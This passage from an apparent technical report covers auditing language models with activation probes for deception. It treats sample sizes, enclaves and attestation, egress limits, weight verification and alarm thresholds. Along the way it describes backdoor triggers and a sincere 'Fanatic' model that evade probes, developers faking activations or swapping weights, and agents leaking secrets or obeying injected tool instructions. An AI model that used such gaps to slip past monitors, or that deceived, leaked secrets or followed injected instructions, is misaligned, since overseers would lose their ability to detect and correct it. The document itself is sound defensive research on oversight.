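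Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a sufficiently complex trigger, one that looks random to anybody without a secret key. The proof assumes that activations are no more informative than the input. But a model with the key in its weights has to compute whether the trigger is present, and the result may be easy to read from its activations even if nobody without the key could predict it from the input. The proof also applies only to complex triggers, and "is this question about weight?" is a very simple one.

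Haralambiev's control experiment is more useful to auditors. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one of similar meaning, the second probe flagged it every time. Replaying the Fanatic's exact words brought the detection rate back to zero. An auditor that tested the probe only on invented text would have thought it worked. Invented text can still be good enough for training, since von Klinski and colleagues trained their best probe entirely on statements and answers written in advance. But at least the test cases should come from the model.

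An auditor worried about sincere but harmful behaviour should probe for harm rather than lying, and collect harmful and harmless replies to similar requests. A probe trained on those replies might catch the Fanatic, because it would not depend on the model representing its own behaviour as dangerous or deceptive.

### How many cases an audit needs

If the auditor's probe does no better than guessing, the model may lack the property, or the test may have been too small to reveal it. Hai and Li derive the number of test cases needed to tell a useful probe from a useless one:

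n ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² / (3 × (AUROC − 0.5)²)

Here n is the total number of cases, half with the property and half without, and AUROC is the probe's true performance. The value z₁ is 1.645 if the auditor accepts a 5% chance of mistaking a useless probe for a useful one, and z₂ is 0.842 if the auditor wants an 80% chance of recognising a useful one. A useless probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n), so with these values the formula requires the true AUROC to be about 2.49 standard deviations above 0.5.

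| True AUROC | Cases in a separate test set | Cases if cross-validating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 825 | 1,616 |
| 0.60 | 207 | 404 |
| 0.70 | 52 | 101 |

Cross-validation lets the auditor test on every example, but the scores are no longer independent because the probes share training data. In simulations with no signal, Hai and Li found that this dependence raised the standard deviation by up to 31%. To be safe, they assume a 40% increase, which multiplies the required number of cases by 1.4², or 1.96.

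When the property is rare, the number of positive cases limits what the test can detect. With 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, a probe needs a true AUROC of about 0.73 for the same 80% chance of success, and raising the negatives to 10,000 makes almost no difference. Adding near-copies of existing cases doesn't help either. When Hai and Li drew so many examples that some repeated, useless probes passed their test 12% of the time instead of the intended 5% or less, despite the safety margin. Two hundred paraphrases of ten scenarios likewise provide far less evidence than 200 separate cases.

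The formula also requires a realistic guess at the probe's AUROC, and contrast pairs encourage optimism. Hai and Li's demographic probes, which scored about 1.0 when every sentence named a group, reached only 0.67 to 0.73 when 30% did and the rest had random labels. They prove that if a share α of the cases carries a very clear signal and the rest carry none, the best possible AUROC is

0.5 + α(2 − α)/2

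which is 0.755 for α = 0.3. If only one transcript in ten contained readable evidence of deception, the ceiling would be 0.595, and the audit would need at least 229 test cases. At one in twenty, it would need 868. Real probes need more, because they also have to learn the direction from limited data, and a more complicated probe is unlikely to help. On Hai and Li's language-model data, a small neural network typically scored 0.015 below the linear probe, and another nonlinear method 0.068 below.

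Hai and Li tested these results on demographic words in models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the numbers are only a planning guide for deception audits. The formula for n relies on general statistics, so it should carry over better than the ceiling does. An auditor that couldn't collect enough cases should report a null result as inconclusive, not as evidence that the model is clean.

Beating chance is also a weak standard. The auditor needs about 250 independent positive cases to measure a true positive rate of about 80% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

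### Working without the target model

The developer can try a probe on its own model as often as it likes, while an outside auditor may get only a few runs. An auditor that doesn't know the conversation format can also make mistakes and miss ways to improve its probe. Von Klinski and colleagues' simplest probe scored 0.628 on the characters' replies when it read the last token of each statement, and 0.900 when it read the token that marks the end of the turn, with the same training statements. An auditor can't make this change without knowing that the end-of-turn token exists and where it is. The developer could supply one fully formatted sample conversation, or apply the format itself and tell the auditor which token is at each position.

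A mock interface can make up for some of the missing trial runs. It is a program that accepts the same commands as the developer's system and returns random numbers in the same layout as real activations. The auditor can use it to find crashes, misread positions, output that breaks the agreed limits, and statistical mistakes. Random numbers contain no information about the labels, so a probe that scores well above 0.5 on them across repeated runs points to leakage between the training and test data. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on random features and found that an earlier version of their significance test raised false alarms 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%.

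A mock interface can't show whether the contrast set works, because there is nothing real to detect. To test it, the auditor needs an open-weight stand-in, a public model on which it can collect real activations. It can then compare contrast sets, look for confounders and settle the pooling rule before the audit. Small stand-ins need little computing power. Yen took 7 to 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card to process the altered biographies with a 7-billion-parameter model. The probe itself rarely needs much either, as Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection results suggest, but running a stand-in close in size to a frontier model does.

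The stand-in should resemble the target in more than size. Cooney and colleagues asked unmodified models about hidden behaviours the models did not have. False confessions made up 17.5% to 20% of answers from Llama-3.3-70B, compared with at most 2.5% from two newer Qwen models. A probe that relies on a model's answers about itself could therefore fail on Llama and still work on a newer model.

Good results on a stand-in don't guarantee good results on the target either. Under the shared character prompt, the probe built from "Are you a helpful AI?" scored 0.325 on Llama, 0.116 on Gemma 3 and 0.916 on Gemma 4. The probe with conflicting instructions varied less, scoring 0.976, 0.900 and 0.988. An auditor should prefer a contrast set that works on several stand-ins, but still has to test it on the target.

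The auditor can reuse the pairs, the code and the rules for choosing a layer, but it has to refit the direction on the target model. If the two models' activations have different lengths, the old weights can't be applied. Equal lengths aren't enough, because the order of the numbers is arbitrary. Reordering them throughout a model and adjusting its weights to match leaves its output unchanged. For example, the toy probe from the first section has w = (3, 0, 1) and b = −9. If a second model stores the same three numbers in reverse, the deceptive reply (3, 2, 1) becomes (1, 2, 3), and its score falls from 1 to −3. The honest reply (1, 0, 2) becomes (2, 0, 1) and scores −2, so the probe now ranks it as more deceptive than the deceptive reply.

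Real models also differ in what they learned, so no simple reordering will align them exactly. Yen cites research suggesting that directions representing truth persist among models that share an ancestor, but not necessarily across model families. If the developer releases an open-weight relative of the target, a direction fitted on that relative may therefore be a useful starting point, but the auditor would still have to test it on labelled cases run through the target.

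## Running the auditor's probe on weights the auditor cannot see

An auditor that has finished its contrast set, its code and its rule for choosing a layer still has to run them on the target's weights, which developers keep secret. If the auditor sends its cases to the developer, it has to trust the scores it gets back. An enclave can avoid this by processing the weights and the cases on a machine that neither side can inspect. A sandbox on the developer's own systems is cheaper, but it leaves the developer in control of the machine.

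### How an outsider checks an enclave

The manufacturer of an enclave-capable processor builds secret numbers into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. A cloud operator who read that memory directly would see only encrypted data.

Encryption is no protection against the software inside the enclave, which could copy the auditor's prompts to the developer. Attestation lets each party check that software before sending anything. *Double Blind Evals* describes a procedure with roughly these steps:

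1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing any part of the file changes it.
2. The auditor and the developer each send the enclave a nonce, a random number that they use only once.
3. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the nonce and a public key that the enclave has just created. The signing key comes from the chip's built-in secrets, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a genuine chip signed the report.
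4. Each party checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
5. If everything matches, each party encrypts its data so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.

Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could run altered software and present an old report from when the machine ran the right version.

The comparison in step 4 is useful only if the auditor knows which software a hash stands for. Reproducible builds solve this because anyone who compiles the same public source code gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. The auditor can compile the code itself or rely on somebody it trusts, and one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution. The lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, are closed source, so everybody has to trust the chip maker for those.

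The developer can upload encrypted weights early and hold back the key until the check succeeds. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a separate authority releases the key, and the weights become readable only inside the measured software and its protected GPU session. Because that authority also keeps the list of acceptable hashes, an auditor should compare the hashes itself, especially if the developer controls the authority.

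Standard attestation of a confidential virtual machine, an enclave large enough to hold a whole operating system, records only its state at start-up (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025). An audit also needs a record of the weights and the contrast set, which are loaded later, so the enclave's software has to hash them too and have the chip sign the result. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system that does this on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For an evaluation, one signed statement covers the hashes of the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the test data and the resulting score. These extra measurements added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

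A valid report also doesn't mean that the software is secure. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues in an enclave service that processes private messages with AI, including eight severe ones that could have let attackers bypass its privacy guarantees. NVIDIA also lists dangers its protection doesn't cover, including malicious software from the model's provider, physical attacks, and side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing.

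### A remote probe run

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate how often a model lies. The auditor has 300 contrast pairs, some labelled test cases, a calibration set of honest transcripts and 10,000 transcripts to score.

The auditor and the developer first agree on what the enclave will do. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a signed plan that lists the inputs, every computing step and the outputs, and that neither side can change alone. For a probe, the plan would include the hash of the weights, the rule for choosing the layer, the pooling rule, the training method and every number that may leave the enclave. The auditor can rehearse the run on a mock interface.

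One side then launches the enclave. In the procedure from *Double Blind Evals*, that side's only special power is to switch the machine off. Both sides check the report, the developer sends the weights, and the auditor uploads its cases and code. The code can stay encrypted until this point. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, explains in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the processor needs the first program unencrypted, but that program can fetch more code from encrypted storage.

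The enclave runs each contrast example through the model. A hook, a small piece of code that runs whenever a layer finishes, copies out the activations the probe will read. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, storing the activations for one token from each of the 600 examples at every layer takes about 157 MB at two bytes per number. Keeping every activation from 10,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens would take about 2.6 terabytes, so the code should score those transcripts as it goes and discard the activations.

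The code fits a probe at each candidate layer, uses the layer rule to choose one, and fixes the threshold on the calibration set. It then scores the labelled test cases and the 10,000 transcripts. If the transcripts are already complete, the model doesn't need to generate text, and the computation can stop at the probe's layer. A filter releases only the agreed totals, such as the number of flags in each group and the AUROC on the test cases. The chip signs a statement that ties those totals to the weights, code and data, and the enclave erases its memory.

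An auditor can't inspect the activations afterwards to find out why a probe failed, so it has to include diagnostics in the plan, such as the score at every layer, the results with shuffled labels and a check that the hook read the right token. If the enclave released only an AUROC of 0.52, the auditor could not tell whether the cause was a formatting mistake or a lack of readable evidence of lying in the model's activations.

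### How much may leave the enclave

Egress control is the set of rules on which results may leave the enclave, and how many. A single score gives away little about an activation, but enough scores reveal all of it. Take the three-number activation from the first section, (2, −3, 4), and suppose the auditor knows only its scores. The direction (3, 0, 1) with b = −9 gives a score of 1. With b = 0, the direction (1, 1, 0) gives −1 and (0, 1, 1) gives 1. If the unknown activation is (x, y, z), then

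3x + z − 9 = 1

x + y = −1

y + z = 1

and the only solution is x = 2, y = −3, z = 4. In general, an activation of d numbers can be calculated exactly from its scores along d independent directions. If W is the matrix with those directions as its rows, the scores are s = Wh + b, so h = W⁻¹(s − b).

Recovering one token's full activation in Llama-3.1-8B takes 4,096 exact scores. If the developer allows only ten directions, 4,086 dimensions of the activation remain unknown. The developer will probably also cap the number of cases, because ten scores on each of a million tokens would still give the auditor ten million numbers about the model's internals.

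A fitted probe can also reveal activations. With one contrast pair, the difference-of-means direction is one activation minus the other, and even with hundreds of pairs, its number of entries reveals the model's width. The developer therefore has good reason to keep the direction inside the enclave. The enclave could save the probe for reuse by encrypting it with a key that only the same software on the same chip can recover. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes this for stored conversation logs.

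Releasing flags or totals instead of scores is safer, but only if the developer also limits the number of runs. An auditor can rerun one transcript with different thresholds and halve the range of possible scores each time, so 16 runs narrow the range by a factor of 65,536. A minimum group size doesn't fully solve the problem. If the enclave releases the number of flags among 1,000 transcripts and then among 999 of them, the difference shows whether the probe flagged the missing one.

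With those limits in place, the leak is tiny. A count between 0 and 1,000 carries about ten bits of information, while one activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each contains 65,536 bits. Even a separate flag for each of 10,000 transcripts adds up to 10,000 bits, less than a sixth of one activation. Auditors should ask for these flags so they can read the flagged transcripts and look for false alarms, and a developer worried about theft has little reason to refuse.

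### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside organisations had tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside an enclave. The enclave was a virtual machine on Google Cloud with one NVIDIA H100. *Double Blind Evals* is the technical report on this pilot.

AVERI tested the model with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute separately ran its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. The non-profit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that handled the uploads, approvals and runs. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind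 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies.

The pilot built on a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI, which used a small public model, GPT-2, and public biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation ran in under two hours once everything was in the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* identifies legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, as the bottleneck in the later pilot. An auditor with only a few weeks of access should therefore settle both before the access period begins.

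*Double Blind Evals* also admits three gaps:

- Not all of the code could be inspected. In the intended design, a developer may hide parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Gemini used proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering to replace. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly. Its source code is open and Google publishes the expected hashes, but each build requires private signing keys.
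- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Together, these gaps weaken the usual argument for enclaves, which is that a cloud provider could cheat only by colluding with the chip maker. Google owned the model AVERI was testing, ran the cloud and helped to verify the report. AVERI therefore had to trust Google at several points where an enclave is supposed to make trust unnecessary.

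The pilot tested only the model's outputs, and hidden code would be a bigger problem for a probe, which reads activations. The approved list stops hidden code from leaking prompts, but it allows the ordinary additions and multiplications that such code would need to compute false activations. Attestation wouldn't reveal this, because the agreed code would in fact have run. An auditor can compare a text reply with replies from the public model, but it has nothing to compare a list of 4,096 numbers with. Planted cases with known labels offer some protection, provided the hidden code can't recognise them.

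### Reading activations from a 744-billion-parameter model

Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave system that lets an auditor capture activations, steer the model, compute gradients with respect to the input, and see which of the model's specialised sub-networks (experts) process each token. Egress controls restrict and monitor what the auditor takes out of the enclave. Tlaie, who worked on the design, had earlier examined with Farrell how outsiders could securely study more than a model's replies (*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, 2025).

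*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar architecture. The paper describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but says the layer through which an auditor would read the model's internals still needs to be built and tested.

Pour Demain has since tested activation capture on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, using enclaves from the company Tinfoil and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The test used *vLLM-lens*, an open-source tool that Alan Cooney developed and UK AISI publishes. The user lists layers in a request and gets their activations back with the model's reply. Each release has a published hash and an entry in a public log that ties it to a version of the source code, so an auditor can check which release an enclave contains.

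The results come from McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post on Tinfoil's own website, and Tinfoil has a commercial interest in them. They put the overhead of enclave protection at 33–38%, and traced most of it to the way the model has to run when vLLM-lens is attached:

| Set-up | Time without enclave protection | Time with enclave protection | Added time |
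|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded instructions, no vLLM-lens | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Instructions one at a time, no vLLM-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Instructions one at a time, with vLLM-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

These times seem to come from a model other than GLM-5.1, because McCann-Sayles and Verma report GLM-5.1's slowdown separately. Protection slowed it by 6.7% with recorded instructions and by 33.4% with vLLM-lens.

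A GPU normally needs hundreds of instructions from the main processor to generate one token. To save time, the serving software records these instructions once and replays them for each new token. The hooks in vLLM-lens are Python code, which a replay skips, so the tool has to turn the recording off. The main processor then sends every instruction separately. Enclave protection encrypts the traffic between the two chips, so the extra traffic adds delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the recording off only for the layers that have hooks.

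The 38% comes from comparing two slow runs. The protected run with vLLM-lens takes almost five times as long as ordinary serving (2.168 s against 0.445 s), mostly because the execution mode changes, which would slow the model even without an enclave. That slowdown would be a problem for a service with millions of users, but it is probably acceptable for an audit of a few thousand transcripts. It should also be smaller for completed transcripts, because the model can process many tokens at once instead of generating them one by one.

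The trial is still much larger in scale than earlier work. A year before, in *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. But the weights of GLM-5.1 are public, so no developer had to decide whether the protection was good enough for a secret model.

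### A sandbox on the developer's systems

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses "clean room" to mean an isolated environment where people can analyse sensitive information with less risk of exposing it. Enclaves and sandboxes are two ways to build one.

| | Enclave | Developer's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the auditor's cases | Nobody outside, if the software is sound | The developer |
| Evidence of which code ran | Signed report | The developer's logs |
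| Evidence of which weights it loaded | Hash in a signed report | The developer's word |
| Tools for reading activations | Part of the software that both sides check | Whatever the developer already uses |
| Fixing a mistake | New code, new hash, new approval | Edit and rerun |

The sandbox is easier in almost every practical respect. The developer probably already has tools for capturing activations from its largest models, which run across many machines, while *Double Blind Evals* still lists enclaves spanning many machines as future work. In the sandbox, an auditor can also fix a formatting mistake in minutes, which matters because a small mistake can make a good probe look useless, as happened with Yen's duplicated start token.

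An auditor who runs a probe in a sandbox has to trust whoever hosts it. A developer that controls the machine could load a different version of the model, read the contrast set or change the scores before releasing them, and the logs might not reveal this because they come from the same machine. The auditor could still choose the contrast set, layer and threshold, so a sandbox protects against cherry-picking better than a developer-supplied probe does, but it doesn't help much against deliberate fraud.

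An auditor could also combine the two by debugging its code on practice cases in the sandbox, then running the fixed plan once on the real cases in an enclave. This would need little time in the enclave and keep the real cases private, although the developer would learn roughly how the probe works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that existing secure audit infrastructure falls short of what is possible, so many auditors will probably have to settle for the sandbox for now.

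### Whether users get the audited weights

Attestation can show that a particular file of weights produced the scores, but not that users are talking to a model with the same weights. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* distinguishes evidence that a claimed process is happening from evidence that nothing else is happening, and an attested pipeline supplies only the first kind by default.

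Before the auditor sends any cases, the developer can hash the weights it has released and publish the hash, which doesn't reveal the weights, in a public log where any edit would be detected. During the audit, the enclave hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the result in its signed report. If the two hashes match, the developer can't have prepared a special version after finding out what the audit would test. It could still have published the hash of a well-behaved model and served users a different one.

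Serving the model from an enclave would close this remaining gap for the users served that way. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the serving enclave looks up the audit in the public log, hashes the model it has loaded, and stops if the hash doesn't match the audited one. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the model and the audit result. The system by Chantasantitam and colleagues can also produce signed evidence for an evaluation and for an individual reply, and a verifier could match the two by the model's hash.

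Some companies are working on enclaves for serving models, mainly to protect users' data and the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for such a system, and Google Cloud (2026) has built one with Apple. An auditor would need these systems to also report the hash of the weights.

Without enclaves for serving, someone could check a random sample of real traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes recording network traffic, committing to the records in advance, and rerunning a random sample in an isolated environment. If a developer used different weights for 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. The rerun would also have to detect the difference reliably, which is harder if the two sets of weights are similar.

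Requiring a matching hash is strict, because a harmless change to the weights alters the hash as completely as a dangerous one. Developers often quantize a model before serving it, which changes the hash. Schnabl and colleagues handle this by quantizing the model inside an enclave, which then signs a statement linking the old hash to the new one. The signed statement proves where the new file came from, but not that the old probe still works on it. If users get the quantized version, the auditor should run the probe on that version.

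The weights are also only part of a deployed system. A developer can change a model's behaviour with a new system prompt or an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. The published record should therefore include hashes of the adapters, the tokenizer and the conversation template, along with any fixed system prompt. If any of these changes, the auditor must decide whether to repeat the audit. A repeat should take much less work than the first run because the pairs and code will be ready.

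### Cryptographic proof of a score

A developer could also prove a score without special hardware. It would publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights, similar to a hash, and then produce a zero-knowledge proof that those weights give the stated score on a particular input. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. But the developer would normally have to see the input, so the auditor's inputs would not stay private.

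The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs for AI models as orders of magnitude slower, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats them as a fallback in case they mature. Proving the probe's own calculation would take little computation, since applying it to an activation of 4,096 numbers needs only 4,096 multiplications and a sum. But proving that the activation is correct means proving every layer that leads up to it, so proving a score from an early layer would take less computation than proving one from a layer near the output. An auditor might also ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen scores instead of all 10,000.

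## Setting the threshold

The plan for a remote run needs a rule for turning scores into flags, and the probe's AUROC doesn't supply one. Adding 10 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 0 would then flag far more transcripts. So an auditor and a developer who accept the same probe, transcripts and high AUROC can still disagree about whether the model passes.

Suppose the auditor and developer have agreed that a model passes if the probe flags fewer than 5% of its transcripts. At a threshold of 0, the probe flags 130 of the 1,100 transcripts in the first section's table (11.8%), and the model fails. At a threshold of 3, the probe flags 50 (4.5%) and the model passes, so whoever sets the threshold decides whether this model passes.

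A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internals to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. One detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on a family of attacks on Llama-2. It caught 11% of those attacks when the threshold was set to flag 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when it was set to flag 7.6%.

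A detector's default threshold can be badly wrong for a new task. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3Guard, a separate model that screens text for safety problems, could detect breaches of regulations. It usually scored breaches higher than non-breaches, with an AUROC of 0.908, but flagged very few breaches at its default threshold. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the TPR with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.158. Resetting the threshold with ten pairs of examples raised the F1 to 0.766.

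A defensible threshold takes six steps:

1. Choose the unit that counts as one alarm, such as a turn or a whole transcript.
2. Choose a false-alarm budget, the highest FPR the audit will accept.
3. Collect independent negatives, which are cases known to lack the property.
4. Set the threshold by its rank among the negatives' scores.
5. Test it on fresh data.
6. Freeze it before scoring the audited transcripts.

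### What counts as one alarm

A probe that scores every turn of a conversation has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each turn has a 5% chance and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40.1% in ten turns (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64.2% in twenty. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that without independence, the rate per turn leaves the rate per conversation largely undetermined. Over ten turns, the rate per conversation could be anywhere from 5%, if any conversation with a false alarm has one on every turn, to 50%, if no conversation has more than one.

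Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured the effect. One AI agent held a secret, such as a login token, and another pressed it to reveal the secret for up to 20 rounds. A probe read the activations of the first agent, Qwen3-32B, just before each of its outputs. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless outputs, the probe caught 31 of the 38 outputs that leaked the secret. But it also raised at least one flag in 59% of the episodes in which the agent never revealed the secret. These episodes had a median of 23 scored outputs, so the expected figure would have been 69% if flags were independent. The actual figure was lower because the flags clustered in the same episodes.

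An overseer who stopped the agent at every flag would therefore have stopped most of the episodes in which it behaved well. Raghav also tried a stricter threshold that flagged only about one in twenty of those well-behaved episodes. It caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes. This result is somewhat optimistic, because Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes to illustrate the trade-off.

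The simplest solution is to give each unit its highest score and set the threshold using those scores. If the auditor will run each task ten times and act on any alarm, the unit is all ten runs together. The negatives should also be about as long as the audited transcripts. Zhang and colleagues allowed their agents up to 60 turns. At an FPR of 1% per turn, again assuming independence, about 45% of 60-turn runs would contain a false alarm, three times the figure for runs of average length.

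### How many false alarms to accept

A strict budget can eliminate most of a probe's detections. Halving the budget from 2% to 1% per turn cut the detection rate of Zhang and colleagues' falsification probe from 57% to 19%. A combined detector raised an alarm whenever this probe, a concealment probe or an evasive-wording probe did. The same change cut its detection rate from 35.9% to 17.9%.

Suppose a better probe catches 57% of deceptive transcripts at an FPR of 1%, and one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. Among a million transcripts, it flags 570 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones. Only 570 of the 10,560 flags are right, or about 5%. In general, if π is the share of cases with the property,

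share of flags that are right = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

At five minutes per transcript, reading all the flags would take 880 hours, or about an hour and a half for each genuine case.

Test sets often hide this problem because such a large share of their examples are positive. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a test of failure detection in which 87% of the agents' runs had failed, so 97–99% of flags were right. For a detector with a TPR of 57.6% and an FPR of 5%, the formula implies that 38% of flags would be right if one run in twenty failed, and 10% if one in a hundred did.

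The best false-alarm budget depends on how bad each kind of error is. Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe on Llama-2 caught about 36% of attacks with a 1% budget and 70% with a 5% budget, averaged over twelve families of attack. Suppose a deception probe had the same rates, and 100 of 10,000 transcripts were deceptive. The 5% budget would catch 34 more of them but raise 396 more false alarms, so it would be worthwhile only if missing a deceptive transcript were worse than about 12 false alarms. If only 10 transcripts were deceptive, missing one would have to be worse than about 118 false alarms.

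An auditor who can put a value on the harm from each kind of error can choose the threshold that minimizes the total harm. In *Neyman-Pearson classification*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018) consider it more natural to set a fixed limit on one kind of error when people can't agree on those values. Such disagreement is likely in an audit, because a false alarm mainly hurts the developer, while a miss mainly hurts everyone else.

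How much a false alarm matters also depends on what follows it. If a person reads each flagged transcript and can recognise deception, a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. If the property is test awareness, reading the transcript may not show whether the alarm was right, so fewer false alarms should be allowed. An automatic second check may not replace a reader. When Raghav required a text classifier or another AI to agree with the probe, both working from the same input, the best pair caught 9 of the 38 leaking episodes, compared with 10 for the probe alone. A second check is more promising if it uses different information, such as the agent's drafted reply.

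### How many negatives a threshold needs

Suppose the auditor scores m honest transcripts and sets the threshold at the highest score. How likely is the true FPR to exceed the budget, α?

Imagine the score that exactly a share α of all honest transcripts exceed. The auditor's threshold is too low only if every one of the m transcripts scored below that point. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this chance at or below δ, the auditor needs

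m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. A 10% budget then requires at least 29 negatives, a 5% budget 59, and a 1% budget 299. With fewer negatives, no score in the set is high enough to justify a threshold. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) notes that such minimums apply even to a score that separates the two classes.

With more negatives, the auditor can allow some of them to score above the threshold. If the threshold is the r-th highest score, it is too low only if at most r − 1 of the negatives lie above the imagined point. The chance of this is

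Σ (from i = 0 to r − 1) C(m, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ⁱ

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. The rank rule picks the largest r for which the sum is at most δ. With 100 negatives and a 5% budget, the sum is 0.037 for r = 2 and 0.118 for r = 3, so the threshold is the second-highest score. The probe then flags only scores strictly above it, which keeps the guarantee valid if several transcripts have the same score.

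| Negatives | Allowed above the threshold, 5% budget | Allowed above the threshold, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | No valid threshold |
| 100 | 1 | No valid threshold |
| 299 | 8 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 4 |

If the threshold is set so that five of the 100 negatives exceed it, the FPR in that sample is 5%, but the true FPR will be above 5% about 62% of the time. Tong and colleagues warn against setting the threshold this way.

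Using the minimum number of negatives keeps the FPR under the limit but reduces detection. A threshold at the highest of 59 scores has an average FPR of 1/60, or 1.7%, so the probe misses cases it could have caught at an FPR of 5%. With 1,000 negatives, the average is 3.9%. This effect appeared in Gao's test on high-stakes conversations, which used data from McKenzie and colleagues. With 69 negatives, the 5% threshold had to be the highest score, and a monitor that combined activations with text flagged only 0.7% of the negative test cases and 64% of the positives.

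The negatives must also be independent, so ten turns of one conversation don't count as ten negatives. In another test, Gao used a probe to predict when an agent using a web browser would fail. The test data alone contained 2,237 moments at which the probe could score the agent, and the AUROC was 0.874. But the calibration set had only 23 independent negative task templates, too few even for a 10% budget, so Gao set no threshold. The probe therefore raised no alarms, and Gao rightly declined to report this as an FPR of zero.

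Tong and colleagues reduce the number of negatives needed by assuming that the data follow bell curves and calculating the threshold from their averages and spread. They had medical data in mind, such as a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the group that required 59. The assumption is risky for probes because a strict threshold depends on a few extreme scores, where it is hardest to check whether the data follow a bell curve. The simplest version of the assumption also requires both groups of scores to have equal spread, but Sadhu and colleagues found that the scores of compliant and non-compliant texts did not.

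### Testing the threshold on fresh data

The rank rule works only if the negatives resemble the cases the probe will score. Transcripts used to train the probe do not resemble them, because training pushes the honest ones towards low scores. When Raghav used the training episodes to set a threshold for whole episodes, it flagged 29% of the well-behaved test episodes instead of about 5%. Sadhu and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the threshold on examples reserved for that purpose.

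Separate negatives can still be too similar to each other. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a detector that compares texts instead of reading activations. It raised no alarms on 192 calibration cases, which would normally support a false positive rate below about 1.6%. But on 192 legitimate requests with new templates and formats, it flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for another.

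Gao found a similar failure with activation probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tools return text containing instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. Just after the agent, Qwen2.5-7B, received such text, the probes used its activations to predict whether it would obey the instructions. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. Gao set the thresholds on 100 negative cases, then ran the test once and changed nothing afterwards.

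A probe that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. These results are not fully comparable, because the AUROC compares single attempts while the threshold applies to whole cases. Two other activation-based monitors had AUROCs of about 0.80 on whole cases and caught one and two of the 38. Although the number of positives was slightly below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, these monitors were clearly of little use at the 5% threshold.

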